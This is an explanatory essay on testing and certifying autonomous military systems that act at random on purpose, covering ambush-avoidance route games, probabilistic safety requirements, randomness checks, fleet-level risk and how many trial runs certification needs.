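# Testing and certifying autonomous systems with deliberately stochastic behavior

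## Why military systems are made to act at random

Some autonomous military systems are designed to choose part of what they do at random, to make them harder for an enemy to predict. A supply vehicle that takes the same road every morning is easy to ambush, and a radio that stays on one frequency is easy to jam. Game theory, the mathematics of choices between opponents, is used to work out in advance how likely the system should be to pick each option. The system then picks at random with those probabilities, and the enemy doesn't learn the choice until it is too late to exploit it.

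Deliberate randomness makes a system harder to test, approve and answer for. People can check whether an ordinary machine does the right thing in a given situation, but with a random one they have to accept a range of actions, each with a probability, and sooner or later the machine will take the least welcome of them. Few authors have written about deliberate randomness in this setting, so most of the usable rules and results have to be extended from neighboring cases.

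### The terms, with one vehicle

An uncrewed supply vehicle might drive every day from a depot to an outpost by one of two roads, A or B. The vehicle's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes (its map, the weather, a report that a bridge is out) into an action. If the policy is "take B unless a flood closes it", anyone who knows the rule and whether B is flooded knows which road the vehicle will take.

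A *stochastic policy* assigns probabilities to several actions and picks one at random. For example, a vehicle might take road A with probability 2/7 and road B with probability 5/7. Each pick is a *draw*, which can be a single action or a whole sequence, such as every turn on a longer trip. The *support* is the set of all possible draws with a probability above zero, however small. If the designers leave in a third road, past a school, at one chance in a thousand, that road belongs to the support, and the vehicle has about a 63 percent chance of taking it at least once in a thousand trips.

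The randomness on board would normally come from a *pseudorandom generator*, an algorithm that turns a short starting value, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone with the algorithm and the seed can regenerate the sequence exactly, which helps investigators but would also help an enemy who stole the seed.

The *approved distribution* is the set of possible behaviors, with their probabilities, that the responsible authority has accepted for stated conditions of use. The policy running on the system can differ from it. For example, the authority might approve a vehicle to take road A two times in seven, and road B otherwise, in daylight. If a later software update changes the probability of road A to one in two, the vehicle is acting outside the approval, even though the authority accepted both roads.

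### The route game

Suppose an ambush causes the supply side a loss of 10 on road A, where help is far away, and 4 on road B. The enemy can set one ambush per trip, and the supply side loses nothing if it avoids the ambush.

Against an enemy who has noticed the habit, always taking A loses 10 a trip and always taking B loses 4, so any fixed choice loses at least 4 a trip.

Now let the vehicle take A with probability *p*. If the enemy waits on A, the expected loss is 10*p*. If the enemy waits on B, it is 4(1 − *p*). A well-informed enemy goes for the larger of the two, so the vehicle's side wants the larger one to be as small as possible. That happens where they are equal:

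10*p* = 4(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 4/14 = 2/7.

The expected loss is then 20/7, about 2.9, wherever the enemy waits. The enemy can also guarantee an expected loss of 20/7, whichever road the vehicle takes, by waiting on A with probability 2/7 and on B with probability 5/7. Neither side can gain if only it changes its probabilities, so game theorists call this pair of strategies an equilibrium.

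The choice of probabilities matters a good deal. A fair coin would lose 5 on average to an enemy waiting on A, which is worse than taking B every day. Under the 2/7 policy, with both sides at equilibrium, the vehicle meets an ambush on 29 trips in 49, about 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for the coin, but most of these ambushes cause the smaller loss. Each trip loses 0, 4 or 10, for an average of 2.9, and the loss of 10 comes up about 8 percent of the time. An officer who finds a wreck on road A, the more dangerous road, therefore has no reason yet to think that anything malfunctioned.

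Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2014), in *A Complete framework for ambush avoidance in realistic environments*, set up this kind of game for convoys and suggest automated delivery vehicles as one use. They multiply the probability of passing through each place on the map by the loss an ambush there would cause, then look for the probabilities that make the largest of these products as small as possible. Both sides know the map and the losses, and each commits before the trip starts without seeing the other's choice. After many trips an enemy can at best work out the probabilities, not the path of the next trip. The guarantee of the 2/7 policy would likewise hold even if the policy were public.

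With more than two separate roads, the same reasoning makes the probability of taking each road inversely proportional to its ambush cost. If all the costs are equal, the chance of an ambush is one divided by the number of roads. Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2016) proved a version of this for whole networks in *Optimal players policies for discrete and continuous ambush games*. In that version, the number of roads is replaced by the largest number of paths that can run from start to finish without sharing a junction. In their small example, three roads leave the origin, but all traffic must then pass through one of two junctions. The enemy concentrates on those two, and the chance of an ambush is 1/2. A system can choose randomly among thousands of paths and still be easy to ambush if they all cross the same bridge.

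When Boidot and colleagues let an ambush cover an area instead of a point, their optimizer could produce paths on which the vehicle circled inside one area for a very long time, because the game did not penalize circling. They had to add a penalty for distance, but a heavy penalty pushes the vehicle back toward a few short paths, which increases the risk. The best distribution of paths against the enemy may therefore include some that no commander would want, and someone has to look for them before the system is approved.

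The other worry is that the game counts only the traveler's losses. Suppose road B runs through a market town, and planners put the civilian harm from an ambush there at 6. An ambush on either road now counts as a loss of 10, so the right policy is to choose the road by a fair coin toss, and the guaranteed average loss rises to 5. The vehicle takes the dangerous road more often than before to keep the fighting out of town. The method works with either set of losses, so a person has to decide which to use.

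### Four reasons why two runs differ

When a vehicle behaves differently in two test runs, the cause may be a random choice that its designers built in. This is the easiest kind of randomness to test because the designers specified the probabilities. The test team can compare observed frequencies with those probabilities, or fix the random seed to remove this variation.

If the behavior still changes with the same seed and the same inputs, the cause is *incidental nondeterminism*, such as two processors finishing in a different order or a rounding error changing the result of a close comparison. Nobody designed or specified it. More often, the inputs differed because of variation in the environment, like rain or a truck stopped on the shoulder.

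Deliberate randomness differs from the uncertainty that comes from not knowing how a learned model works. A learned model gets its behavior from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. It may always give the same output for the same input and still surprise people, because nobody can predict how it will respond to a new input.

Designers choose only the first of the four, and most of the writing on testing autonomy concerns the others. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from a nonprofit that advises the US government, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue that there are too many combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions for testers to try even a representative sample. They also argue that statistical sampling won't solve this, because nobody is likely to know the distributions to sample from. That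 last point doesn't apply to a random draw that designers build in, because its distribution is known exactly.

This exception is narrow, because the vehicle makes the random draw only after it has decided which roads are open. If its cameras wrongly show B as blocked on one day in ten, and it always takes A on those days, it will use A on about 36 percent of days instead of 29, even though the random generator is working correctly. Sparrow and colleagues point out that when a machine responds badly, testers cannot tell from outside whether perception, reasoning or the selection of an action went wrong. Making the selection random adds another possible cause.

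Debates about autonomous weapons often don't distinguish between these kinds of unpredictability. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) told governments meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that predictability comes in degrees, which could in theory be expressed as a probability. This applies well to a random policy. But the causes of failure Wallach then listed are all unwanted, such as human error, design flaws and rare events that people misjudge or never think of. The supply vehicle's next trip is unpredictable on purpose, and its record over a year should be more predictable than that of most machines.

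### Older equipment with chance built in

Frequency-hopping radios are the clearest precedent. In the American Have Quick system for aircraft and SINCGARS for ground units, the transmitter and receiver switch channels together in an order set by a code they share. A jammer without the code can disrupt a channel only while the radios are using it. The code effectively serves as the seed for a pseudorandom generator, and an unlucky choice of channel causes only a burst of static.

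Naval mines can be unpredictable to an enemy without acting at random. The U.S. Navy's *Mine Warfare* manual describes a ship counter, which keeps a mine from firing until it has registered a preset number of ships and then lets it fire at the next one. A minesweeping crew that has passed over the mine five times cannot be sure that the sixth pass is safe, but the count is not random, because someone sets it before laying the mine. The manual also lists a "probability actuator", which keeps a mine active for only a certain number of seconds in each period, but the description does not mention choosing those seconds at random. Mines can also arm after a delay of several minutes to a year, which makes a minefield seem to refill itself after a sweep.

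The HB 876 was a British bomblet that aircraft scattered over an airfield, along with runway-cratering charges, to keep repair crews away. Each JP233 dispenser held 215 of them, with "variable self-destruct fuzes to slow enemy repair teams", according to the US *Gulf War Air Power Survey* as quoted by a Usenet poster named Mark. The delays ran from a few minutes to more than a day. A British minister told Parliament that the bomblets would normally destroy themselves within hours and that the precise timings were classified, according to Hansard (1996), the official record of debates. So the delays were preset, like the mine's ship count, and secrecy rather than randomness kept repair crews from predicting them. An American bomblet, the BLU-36, did have a random delay fuze.

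A runway repair crew cannot tell whether a bomblet's delay was secretly set in advance or generated at random by its fuze. The difference matters to testers and investigators, who can look up a preset delay afterwards and check whether the bomblet detonated on schedule. If the fuze generated the delay, they can look it up only if the fuze also recorded it.

Britain gave up the HB 876 for reasons unrelated to its varied timing. Hansard (1997) records that the government classed it as an anti-personnel mine under an amended protocol to the same UN convention. The defence ministry was satisfied that the HB 876 met the protocol's criteria for how reliably such mines must destroy and deactivate themselves, but it still suspended use of the JP233, except in an emergency, and promised to withdraw it. Hansard (1999) shows that the air force had taken its stocks out of service by May 1999 because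 the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, prohibited the weapon.

### Where the randomness can sit

A designer can put the random choice in several places, and what a bad draw can do to civilians depends heavily on which. Any ranking is a judgment and not a measurement, but from mildest to worst it probably runs like this:

1. **Emissions.** When to switch on a radar, or which channel to use. The likely harm is interference with someone else's signals.
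2. **Timing of movement.** A vehicle that leaves at a random hour may meet the school run. The timing of an explosion belongs much further down the list.
3. **Route.** The draw decides whose street the vehicle uses, and so where an ambush and the return fire would happen.
4. **Evasive maneuver.** A random swerve at speed can kill a bystander directly, and nobody has time to step in.
5. **Order of targets.** Even if every target on the list is lawful, a building that was empty at noon may be full at five.
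6. **Whether to engage.** There is a tactical case for chance here, since an enemy can use decoys to empty a battery that always fires at the first contact. But the draw now decides whether anyone gets shot at, and if the system has misidentified a bus, only luck protects the passengers.

The payload can change this order. Wallach cites the common formula that risk is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences, and the same software does far more damage with a ballistic missile than with a machine gun.

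### The tests and the law, briefly

Before a force fields such a system, engineers do *developmental testing* to check whether the design meets its technical specification. In *operational testing*, ordinary military users try the system under realistic conditions to find out whether it works for the job. In a *legal review*, a state examines whether a new weapon could be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to conduct this review.

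Three rules of the law of war often come up in such reviews. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters, and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at the fighters and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack*, the subject of Article 57 of the same treaty, means taking feasible steps to spare civilians. All three govern attacks, so they mostly don't apply to an unarmed supply vehicle that chooses its road at random. They apply in full when a random draw decides which target a weapon hits or whether it fires, and none of them mentions choosing by chance.

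## Writing performance requirements as probabilities

Before anyone can test or review a system, someone has to write down what it is supposed to do. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), engineers can usually do this for hardware, power and communications, but their requirements for autonomous behavior tend to be too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test.

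The guidebook's example is a robot arm that has to avoid objects in its workspace while it picks up a tool. Systems engineers with no background in autonomy may overspecify the task by requiring that the arm touch no objects and also that it grasp the tool, which is an object. They may then try to fix this by listing things to avoid, but no list can include everything that might appear in the workspace. Or they may remove every behavior except the highest-level goal because they consider the rest untestable, which leaves the designer guessing what the arm needs to do.

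The department advises writing what the system should do and not how, unless the "how" is itself a requirement. Deliberate randomness is one such exception, since a supply vehicle has to reach the outpost and be hard to predict on the way. The guidebook also tells engineers to document the operating conditions they assume. Planners leave a lot unsaid when they write for human crews, and a machine can't fill in those gaps as a crew can.

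### The parts of a requirement

Take the requirement "the vehicle shall normally keep away from the market". Nobody can test this. "Normally" could mean nine trips in ten or 999 in 1,000, and the market may be open only on Tuesdays. A testable version needs five parts:

- **Event:** the vehicle enters the market square while the market is open.
- **Conditions:** a daylight trip from the depot to the outpost, with roads A and B both open.
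- **Unit of exposure:** one sortie, from leaving the depot to reaching the outpost.
- **Limit:** a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.
- **Confidence level:** 95 percent.

On a daylight sortie from the depot to the outpost, with both roads open, the probability that the vehicle enters the market square during market hours shall be at most 0.001, shown with 95 percent confidence.

The 0.001 describes the vehicle and the 95 percent describes the test, though people easily mix them up. If many teams repeated the whole test, at least 95 percent of them would get a correct upper bound on the vehicle's failure probability. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) presents acceptance tests of this kind for robots, including robots with stochastic policies. At 95 percent confidence, a robot whose failure probability exceeds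 the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The guarantee assumes that the test runs are independent and that the simulator matches the real world, which it never quite does. Showing that a robot meets a smaller limit takes more trials.

### Actions that must never be possible

For some actions, the right probability limit is zero. If the vehicle must never choose the road past the school, the requirement is a limit on the distribution's support, the set of choices with nonzero probability, and no amount of driving can prove that the vehicle meets it. A vehicle that takes the school road once in 10,000 trips would have about a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 test trips without taking it. Engineers can sometimes use the design to prove that the vehicle meets the requirement. In the simplest case, they delete the school road from the list of roads that the software chooses from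 at random, then check that no other part of the software can put it back.

Researchers in a field called control improvisation work on deliberate randomness directly. They generate controllers from a specification that requires random behavior. Fremont and Seshia (2018), in *Reactive Control Improvisation*, use three constraints, which have to hold against every possible opponent:

- Hard: P(behavior is in *I*) = 1, where *I* is the set of permitted behaviors.
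- Soft: P(behavior is in *A*) ≥ 1 − ε, where *A* is a preferred subset of *I*.
- Randomness: P(*b*) ≤ ρ for every single behavior *b*.

*Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications* (2015) defines the hard constraint as a condition that the support lie inside the permitted set.

Fremont and Seshia's example is a patrol drone on a seven-by-seven grid. It must visit four places within 30 moves without hitting a second, possibly hostile drone. With probability at least 3/4, it must also avoid visiting any of the four twice. Capping the probability of any single route at ρ = 1/5 would force the drone to have at least five different routes, but the algorithm found a controller that follows no single route with a probability above about two in a trillion. The proof that the drones never collide holds only if the other drone cannot enter five central squares.

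The supply vehicle has the same weakness. A proof about the support covers only what the software selects based on its estimated position. If that estimate is off by one street, the vehicle can drive past the school even though the software selected a different road. "Never drives past the school" should therefore be split into two requirements. The first is that the software never selects that road, which engineers can prove. The second is that the vehicle rarely ends up there by mistake, and testers have to estimate how often it does.

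Estimation is unavoidable for most harms, because the designers control only part of the probability:

P(harm) = Σ π(*a*) × *h*(*a*)

Here π(*a*) is the probability that the policy picks action *a*, and *h*(*a*) is the probability of harm given that action. The designers set π, but *h* depends on things like brakes, weather and pedestrians, and has to be measured.

Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe how formal methods search exhaustively for dangerous states, which gets very hard when the number of states grows very large. I expect the support to be provable for a random choice from a short list of roads, but mostly not for a learned driving policy.

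### The average, the worst condition and the tail

Suppose the vehicle's chance of entering the market square is 0.0004 per sortie in clear weather and 0.005 in fog, and that one sortie in ten is foggy. The average is

0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00086,

which is under the limit of 0.001. In fog, though, the vehicle exceeds the limit five times over. If the unit moves to a coast where four sorties in ten are foggy, the average rises to 0.00224 and the same vehicle fails.

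A limit *L* on the average has the form Σ *w*(*c*) *q*(*c*) ≤ *L*, where *w*(*c*) is the share of sorties in condition *c* and *q*(*c*) is the failure probability there. A limit on the worst permitted condition is max *q*(*c*) ≤ *L*. For harm to civilians the second form seems clearly better, because people who live where it is foggy get no benefit from safe driving elsewhere. It also makes the approving authority choose between paying for better sensors and forbidding sorties in fog.

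Both forms treat the event as something that happens or doesn't. When losses vary in size, the approving authority may also want to limit the bad end of the distribution, called the tail. A *chance constraint* requires the loss to stay within a set amount *c* with at least a set probability τ:

P(loss ≤ *c*) ≥ τ

The *value at risk* at level τ, VaR(τ), is the smallest amount that satisfies this. It doesn't reflect how bad the remaining cases are. *Conditional value at risk* does, because it is the average loss over the worst 1 − τ of cases:

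CVaR(τ) = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ VaR(γ) dγ, with γ running from τ to 1

The route game from the previous section, where an ambush causes a loss of 10 on road A and 4 on road B, shows how much these measures can differ.

| Policy and enemy | Average loss | Chance of losing 10 | VaR(0.9) | CVaR(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B, enemy always on B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2/7 policy, enemy at equilibrium | 2.9 | 8% | 4 | 8.9 |
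| 2/7 policy, enemy always on A | 2.9 | 29% | 10 | 10 |

Randomizing lowers the average loss but more than doubles the loss on the worst tenth of trips. The game's guarantee also covers only the average. If the enemy always waits on A, the average stays at 2.9, but the vehicle loses 10 on 29 percent of trips instead of 8 percent. To keep the chance of losing 10 at or below 10 percent whatever the enemy does, the vehicle could take A on at most one trip in ten, which would raise its guaranteed average loss to 3.6. An authority that sets a tail limit after the designers have finished may therefore rule out the random policy with the best guaranteed average.

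Tail limits are also harder to test. Vincent and colleagues point out that no finite set of runs can bound the average or the conditional value at risk unless the testers already know something about the largest losses, such as a cap. Otherwise, a rare, enormous loss could be missing from the sample. Testers can bound value at risk without a cap, but only because it ignores how large those losses are.

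### The same limits in logic

If engineers want software to check a requirement, they have to write it in a formal language. Probabilistic temporal logic uses P for a bound on a probability, G for "at every moment from now on" and F for "now or at some later moment". The limit on the support and the limit on the market square look like this:

`P<=0 [ F school ]`

`P>=1 [ G (depart => P<=0.001 [ F<=90 square ]) ]`

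The first line means the probability of ever choosing the school road is zero. The second means whenever the vehicle departs under the stated conditions, the probability that it enters the market square within 90 time steps is at most 0.001. Neither line includes the confidence level, because it is a property of the test.

The meaning of a probabilistic requirement depends on which part of the sentence the probability bound covers. Suppose a vehicle must stop with probability 0.99 when a pedestrian steps out, and the engineer applies the 0.99 to the whole sentence: with probability 0.99, if a pedestrian steps out, the vehicle stops. If pedestrians step out on only one sortie in 200, a vehicle that never stops still passes, because no pedestrian steps out on the other 99.5 percent of sorties. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements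 from Structured Natural Language*, attached the probability to the response alone when they added probabilities to FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English into logic. The bound then also applies separately in every state where the condition holds, so if the model already distinguishes fog from clear weather at departure, good results in one cannot make up for bad results in the other.

Their aviation case study shows how a requirement written in plain English can go wrong. One requirement is that a detector catch intrusions on a runway "with probability greater than 0.99%", which, read literally, would allow it to miss 99 in 100. The formal version uses 0.9999. The tool could express 334 of the 391 published requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected. Their automatic checks also caught mistakes that they, though experienced logicians, had made in formulas.

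Programs called model checkers can then calculate whether a model of the system satisfies the formula. The answer is exact for the model, but the model still needs a figure for how often pedestrians step out.

### Checking that the system really randomizes

A vehicle that takes road B every day could satisfy the limits on the school road and the market square and still be ambushed because its route is predictable. Deliberate randomness therefore needs its own requirement, such as "when both roads are open, the vehicle shall choose A with probability 2/7, independently of its earlier choices". Fremont and Seshia note that a requirement like theirs applies to the whole distribution of behaviors rather than to any single behavior, and that existing specification languages cannot express it concisely.

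The usual check on frequencies is the chi-square test, which compares the observed count *O* of each option with the expected count *E*:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

Over 700 trips, a vehicle following the 2/7 policy should take A about 200 times and B about 500 times. If the log shows 240 and 460, then χ² = 1600/200 + 1600/500 = 11.2. With two options, a correct vehicle's χ² exceeds 3.84 in only 5 percent of tests and would reach 11.2 in fewer than 1 in 1,000, so the testers should reject this vehicle.

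However, the testers have to count only the trips on which the software registered both roads as open. If they count every trip, the vehicle described earlier, whose cameras wrongly show B as blocked one day in ten, would take A on about 250 of the 700 trips, for a χ² of 17.5. With the restricted count, the camera fault doesn't affect this test, and the testers can look for it in the cameras.

Passing doesn't mean the frequencies are exactly right, either. A vehicle that took A 30 percent of the time would usually pass a 700-trip test. Writing a range into the requirement, say 25 to 32 percent, is more honest. *Control Improvisation* (2017) generalizes this with a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each behavior.

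The larger problem is that the χ² test ignores the order of the trips. Suppose the vehicle repeatedly drives the sequence A, A, B, B, B, B, B. After 700 trips it has taken A exactly 200 times and B 500 times, so χ² is zero, a perfect score, even though an enemy who watched for two weeks could predict every later trip.

Testers can catch this pattern by dividing the log into 350 successive pairs of trips. If the choices were independent, about 29 pairs would be AA, 71 AB, 71 BA and 179 BB. The repeating vehicle produces 50, 50, 50 and 200, so χ² is 31.5, above the threshold of 7.81 for four categories. But the pair test can miss a longer pattern. A pseudorandom generator that restarts from the same seed every Monday might pass every test on one week's trips and still produce the same choices every week, so testers should also restart the system and compare the runs.

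Fremont and Seshia's limit ρ applies to whole sequences, so it deals with patterns more directly. Under the real 2/7 policy, the most likely week is seven trips on B, at about 9.5 percent. A limit of 10 percent on any single week would therefore allow the real policy and rule out the repeating one, which produces the same week with a probability of 100 percent. Because the limit concerns probabilities, testers can't check it from one log and need the design or logs from many fresh starts.

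Someone also has to decide which differences count. Two routes that differ at one street corner and then cross the same bridge are different sequences, but the difference doesn't matter to an enemy waiting at the bridge. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) lets the designer label behaviors and require variety among the labels while limiting the expected cost. For the vehicle, the label could be the bridge it crosses. More variety usually reduces performance. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (2021) treats this as a natural trade-off, so the authority should set the variety requirement and the cost limit together.

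### A small probability over many sorties

A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per sortie sounds small. Over 5,000 sorties it means 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 expected events, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3 percent.

The formula multiplies the chances of getting through each sortie without an event. Reliability engineers use the same rule for a machine whose parts must all work, and NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ship systems, traces it to German missile engineers in the Second World War.

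The multiplication assumes that sorties are independent, but the expected number of events doesn't depend on that assumption. The difference matters for random systems when vehicles share a seed. Suppose 50 vehicles each drive once a day for 100 days, and the harmful event is one particular draw. If all the vehicles make the same draw as each other on any given day, the expected number of events is still five. But the chance of any event falls to about 10 percent, and if one occurs, all 50 vehicles do the same harmful thing on the same day. A fleet requirement should specify whether such simultaneous events are acceptable.

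Existing military practice has a scale for such probabilities. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, rates each hazard by severity and probability. Its appendix offers these levels as an example:

| Level | Probability | Meaning for a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | Happens continuously |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Happens frequently |
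| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Happens several times |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect |
| Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Unlikely, but possible |
| Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur |

"Eliminated" corresponds to a limit on the distribution's support, and the other levels correspond to limits on probability. Applying the standard to deliberate random draws is a fairly natural extension, since it was written for hazards in general.

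The probability is the number of mishaps divided by the exposure, and the standard lets engineers measure exposure in item lifetimes, missile firings, flight hours or miles, among other units. An engineer can therefore lower a hazard's risk rating by switching from sorties to miles, with no change to the vehicle. Suppose a hazard causes a mishap on 1 in 1,000 sorties, each 50 miles long. Its probability is Occasional per sortie but Remote per mile, at 1 in 50,000. Over a working life of 500 sorties, the chance of at least one mishap is 39 percent, which is Frequent. For a hazard of the worst severity, Frequent and Occasional both count as high risk, but Remote counts only as serious.

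The US military's mine-resistant trucks (MRAPs) show how loose the labels can be. Smith, a safety specialist at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, reported that the 20,000 trucks in the war zone had 751 rollovers in about five years, 21 of which killed a total of 32 Americans. The hazard was rated Occasional. Dividing by the number of trucks gives nearly 4 rollovers per 100, which would be Probable on the numerical scale. Fatal rollovers come to about 1 per 1,000 trucks, which barely qualifies as Occasional. Smith conceded that such ratings are professional judgments that others can dispute.

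The authority that approves the system for use across the force should probably set the limit for the whole fleet, because it can see the total number of sorties and restrict it. The test team can measure a probability per sortie, but it doesn't decide how many sorties there will be. A unit commander decides that for one unit and may never see an event, even while the fleet has several a year. MIL-STD-882E already calls for a defined fleet size, and the approval should add a number of sorties and a period.

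The authority can then work backward from the total risk it will accept to a limit per sortie. If it accepts at most a 10 percent chance of any such event in 5,000 independent sorties, the limit must be about 1 in 47,500 per sortie rather than 1 in 1,000. If commanders later want 10,000 sorties, they need a vehicle with half the risk per sortie, or the authority must accept a higher total risk.

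## How many trials certification takes, and what the number assumes

The limit on the supply vehicle's chance of entering the market square was 1 in 1,000 per sortie. The test team checks this by running the vehicle many times and counting the failures, so it needs to know how many runs without a failure are enough.

If the vehicle fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, it gets through *n* runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a confidence level *C*, a vehicle right at the limit should have at most a 1 − *C* chance of doing that:

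(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*, which gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 clean runs at 95 percent confidence and 1,609 at 80 percent. The lower confidence level cuts the number of runs by nearly half, but a vehicle at the limit then passes one time in five instead of one time in twenty. At 95 percent, dividing 3 by the limit gives almost the same answer. The limit of 1 in 47,500, derived from a fleet's total risk, therefore requires about 142,000 clean runs.

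The formula does not depend on how complicated the vehicle is, and Vincent and colleagues make the same point about their own bounds. A vehicle that chooses its road at random needs no more runs than one that always takes road B, as long as it makes a new random choice on every run.

### What one failure costs

One failure in 2,995 runs doesn't show that the vehicle is bad, but the team can no longer claim 1 in 1,000. The standard way to work out what it can claim is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. After *k* failures in *n* runs, the bound is the largest failure probability *q* at which *k* or fewer failures would still have had a reasonable chance of happening:

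upper bound = max { *q* : P(at most *k* failures in *n* runs) ≥ 1 − *C* }

With no failures, this reduces to the rule above. With one failure in 2,995 runs, the bound at 95 percent confidence is about 1 in 630. To restore a bound of 1 in 1,000, the team needs 4,742 runs in total, with no second failure.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing learned policies that a buyer can run but can't inspect. The numbers it calculates, shown in the last column here, are for a looser limit of 5 percent at 90 percent confidence.

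| Failures seen | Runs needed: 1 in 1,000 at 95% | Runs needed: 5 in 100 at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 45 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 77 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 105 |
| 3 | 7,752 | 132 |

The team has to choose its row before the test starts. If it plans 2,995 runs but is willing to extend the test to 4,742 after one failure, a vehicle exactly at the limit can pass either with no failures in the first 2,995 runs or with only one in all 4,742. This raises its chance of passing from 5 percent to 7.6 percent, and the chance rises further if the team is also willing to extend the test after a second failure.

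### Good vehicles that fail the test

The 5 percent covers only the risk that a bad vehicle passes. The zero-failure test can also reject good vehicles. A vehicle that fails on 1 sortie in 5,000 is five times better than it needs to be, but it has about a 45 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would need a failure probability of about 1 in 28,000.

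Tests with more runs better distinguish good systems from bad ones. Vincent and colleagues plotted this effect for tests of 10 to 500 runs, with a requirement of 70 percent success at 80 percent confidence. A robot with a true success rate of 80 percent passes their 10-run test only about 38 percent of the time, but passes the 100-run test about 91 percent of the time. Similarly, if the supply vehicle team makes 7,752 runs and allows three failures, it rejects a vehicle that fails once in 5,000 runs on average only about 7 percent of the time, while a vehicle at the maximum allowed failure rate still has a 5 percent chance of passing.

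The statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test in the 1940s that doesn't require fixing the number of runs in advance. The team keeps a running score of whether a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000 better explains the results. Each clean run moves the score slightly toward acceptance, and each failure moves it back about as far as 2,000 clean runs move it forward. Suppose the team tolerates a 5 percent chance of accepting a vehicle that fails 1 in 1,000 runs and a 10 percent chance of rejecting one that fails 1 in 5,000. It then accepts the vehicle after about 3,600 clean runs, or about 5,600 with one failure, and rejects it if two failures come within the first 1,200 or so.

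The good vehicle finishes this test after about 5,000 runs on average, compared with 7,752 under the fixed plan. But nobody knows the end date in advance, which is awkward for a team that has to book a test range.

### Scenarios and seeds

These numbers assume independent runs, which are easy to miscount when the system is random. Each run combines a scenario (the weather, the traffic, where the enemy is) with a seed, which fixes the vehicle's own random choices. Runs of the same scenario share conditions such as fog or a badly parked truck, so their results tend to be similar. If a team builds 100 scenarios and runs each on 30 seeds, it has 3,000 runs, but they aren't all independent and may not be enough for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

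Survey statisticians have a correction for this. If *r* is the correlation between two runs in the same scenario, and each scenario gets *m* seeds, then *N* runs are worth

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth 3,000/3.9, or about 770. If all of them are clean, the team can claim about 1 in 260 at 95 percent confidence. Adding seeds barely helps, because even an unlimited number of seeds on these 100 scenarios would be worth at most 1,000 independent runs. Running 3,000 different scenarios once each would be worth the full 3,000.

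The correction is exact for the uncertainty of an average, but only approximate for a bound based on zero failures. The correlation is also hard to know, because the team can't tell from a test without failures whether failures cluster. The team can estimate it from something it observes more often, such as how close the vehicle came to the market square. Or it can assume the worst case and count each scenario once, so that 3,000 clean runs count as 100 and the bound is about 3 percent.

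The best number of seeds per scenario depends mostly on the resources needed to set up a new scenario. If setup takes *c* times the resources of an extra run, the best number is √(*c*(1 − *r*)/*r*), where *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. This is 3√*c* when *r* is 0.1. Thirty seeds then make sense when *c* is 100, as it might be on a range where a crew has to move trucks and mock buildings. In a simulator that generates scenarios automatically, setup takes almost no extra resources, so nearly every run should have a new scenario.

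When the requirement applies to each condition separately, more of the trial budget should go to repeating each condition with different seeds. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) study systems whose behavior and disturbances are both unknown. Their guarantee separately specifies the share of states it covers and the probability of staying safe in each of those states. They prefer to sample many disturbances per state, because a single unlucky disturbance can make a safe state look unsafe. Their guarantee covers only the next time step.

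The same two-part guarantee would suit a random policy, with scenarios in place of states and seeds in place of disturbances, but it would take many runs. By simple counting, showing that at least 99 percent of scenarios have a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 takes 299 scenarios, each with 2,995 runs without a failure. That is nearly 900,000 runs, before any allowance for the chance that some of the 299 separate bounds are wrong.

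The worst choice is to use one seed for the whole test, as engineers do when they debug, because the test then covers only one draw from the policy. If that seed makes the vehicle choose road B, all 3,000 runs take road B. If trips on road A fail 1 percent of the time and trips on road B never do, the 2/7 policy fails on 1 trip in 350, nearly three times the limit, and the fixed-seed test can't detect it.

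The test team should therefore generate fresh seeds by a rule set beforehand and count every run. Otherwise a developer could try several sets of seeds and report the best one. Vincent and colleagues describe the same problem for policies. If someone tests 100 identical policies and picks the lowest bound, it will be too low because it comes from the luckiest test. With ten candidates at 95 percent confidence each, confidence in the selected bound can drop to 0.95^10, about 60 percent. To restore it to 95 percent, each candidate needs 5,273 clean runs instead of 2,995.

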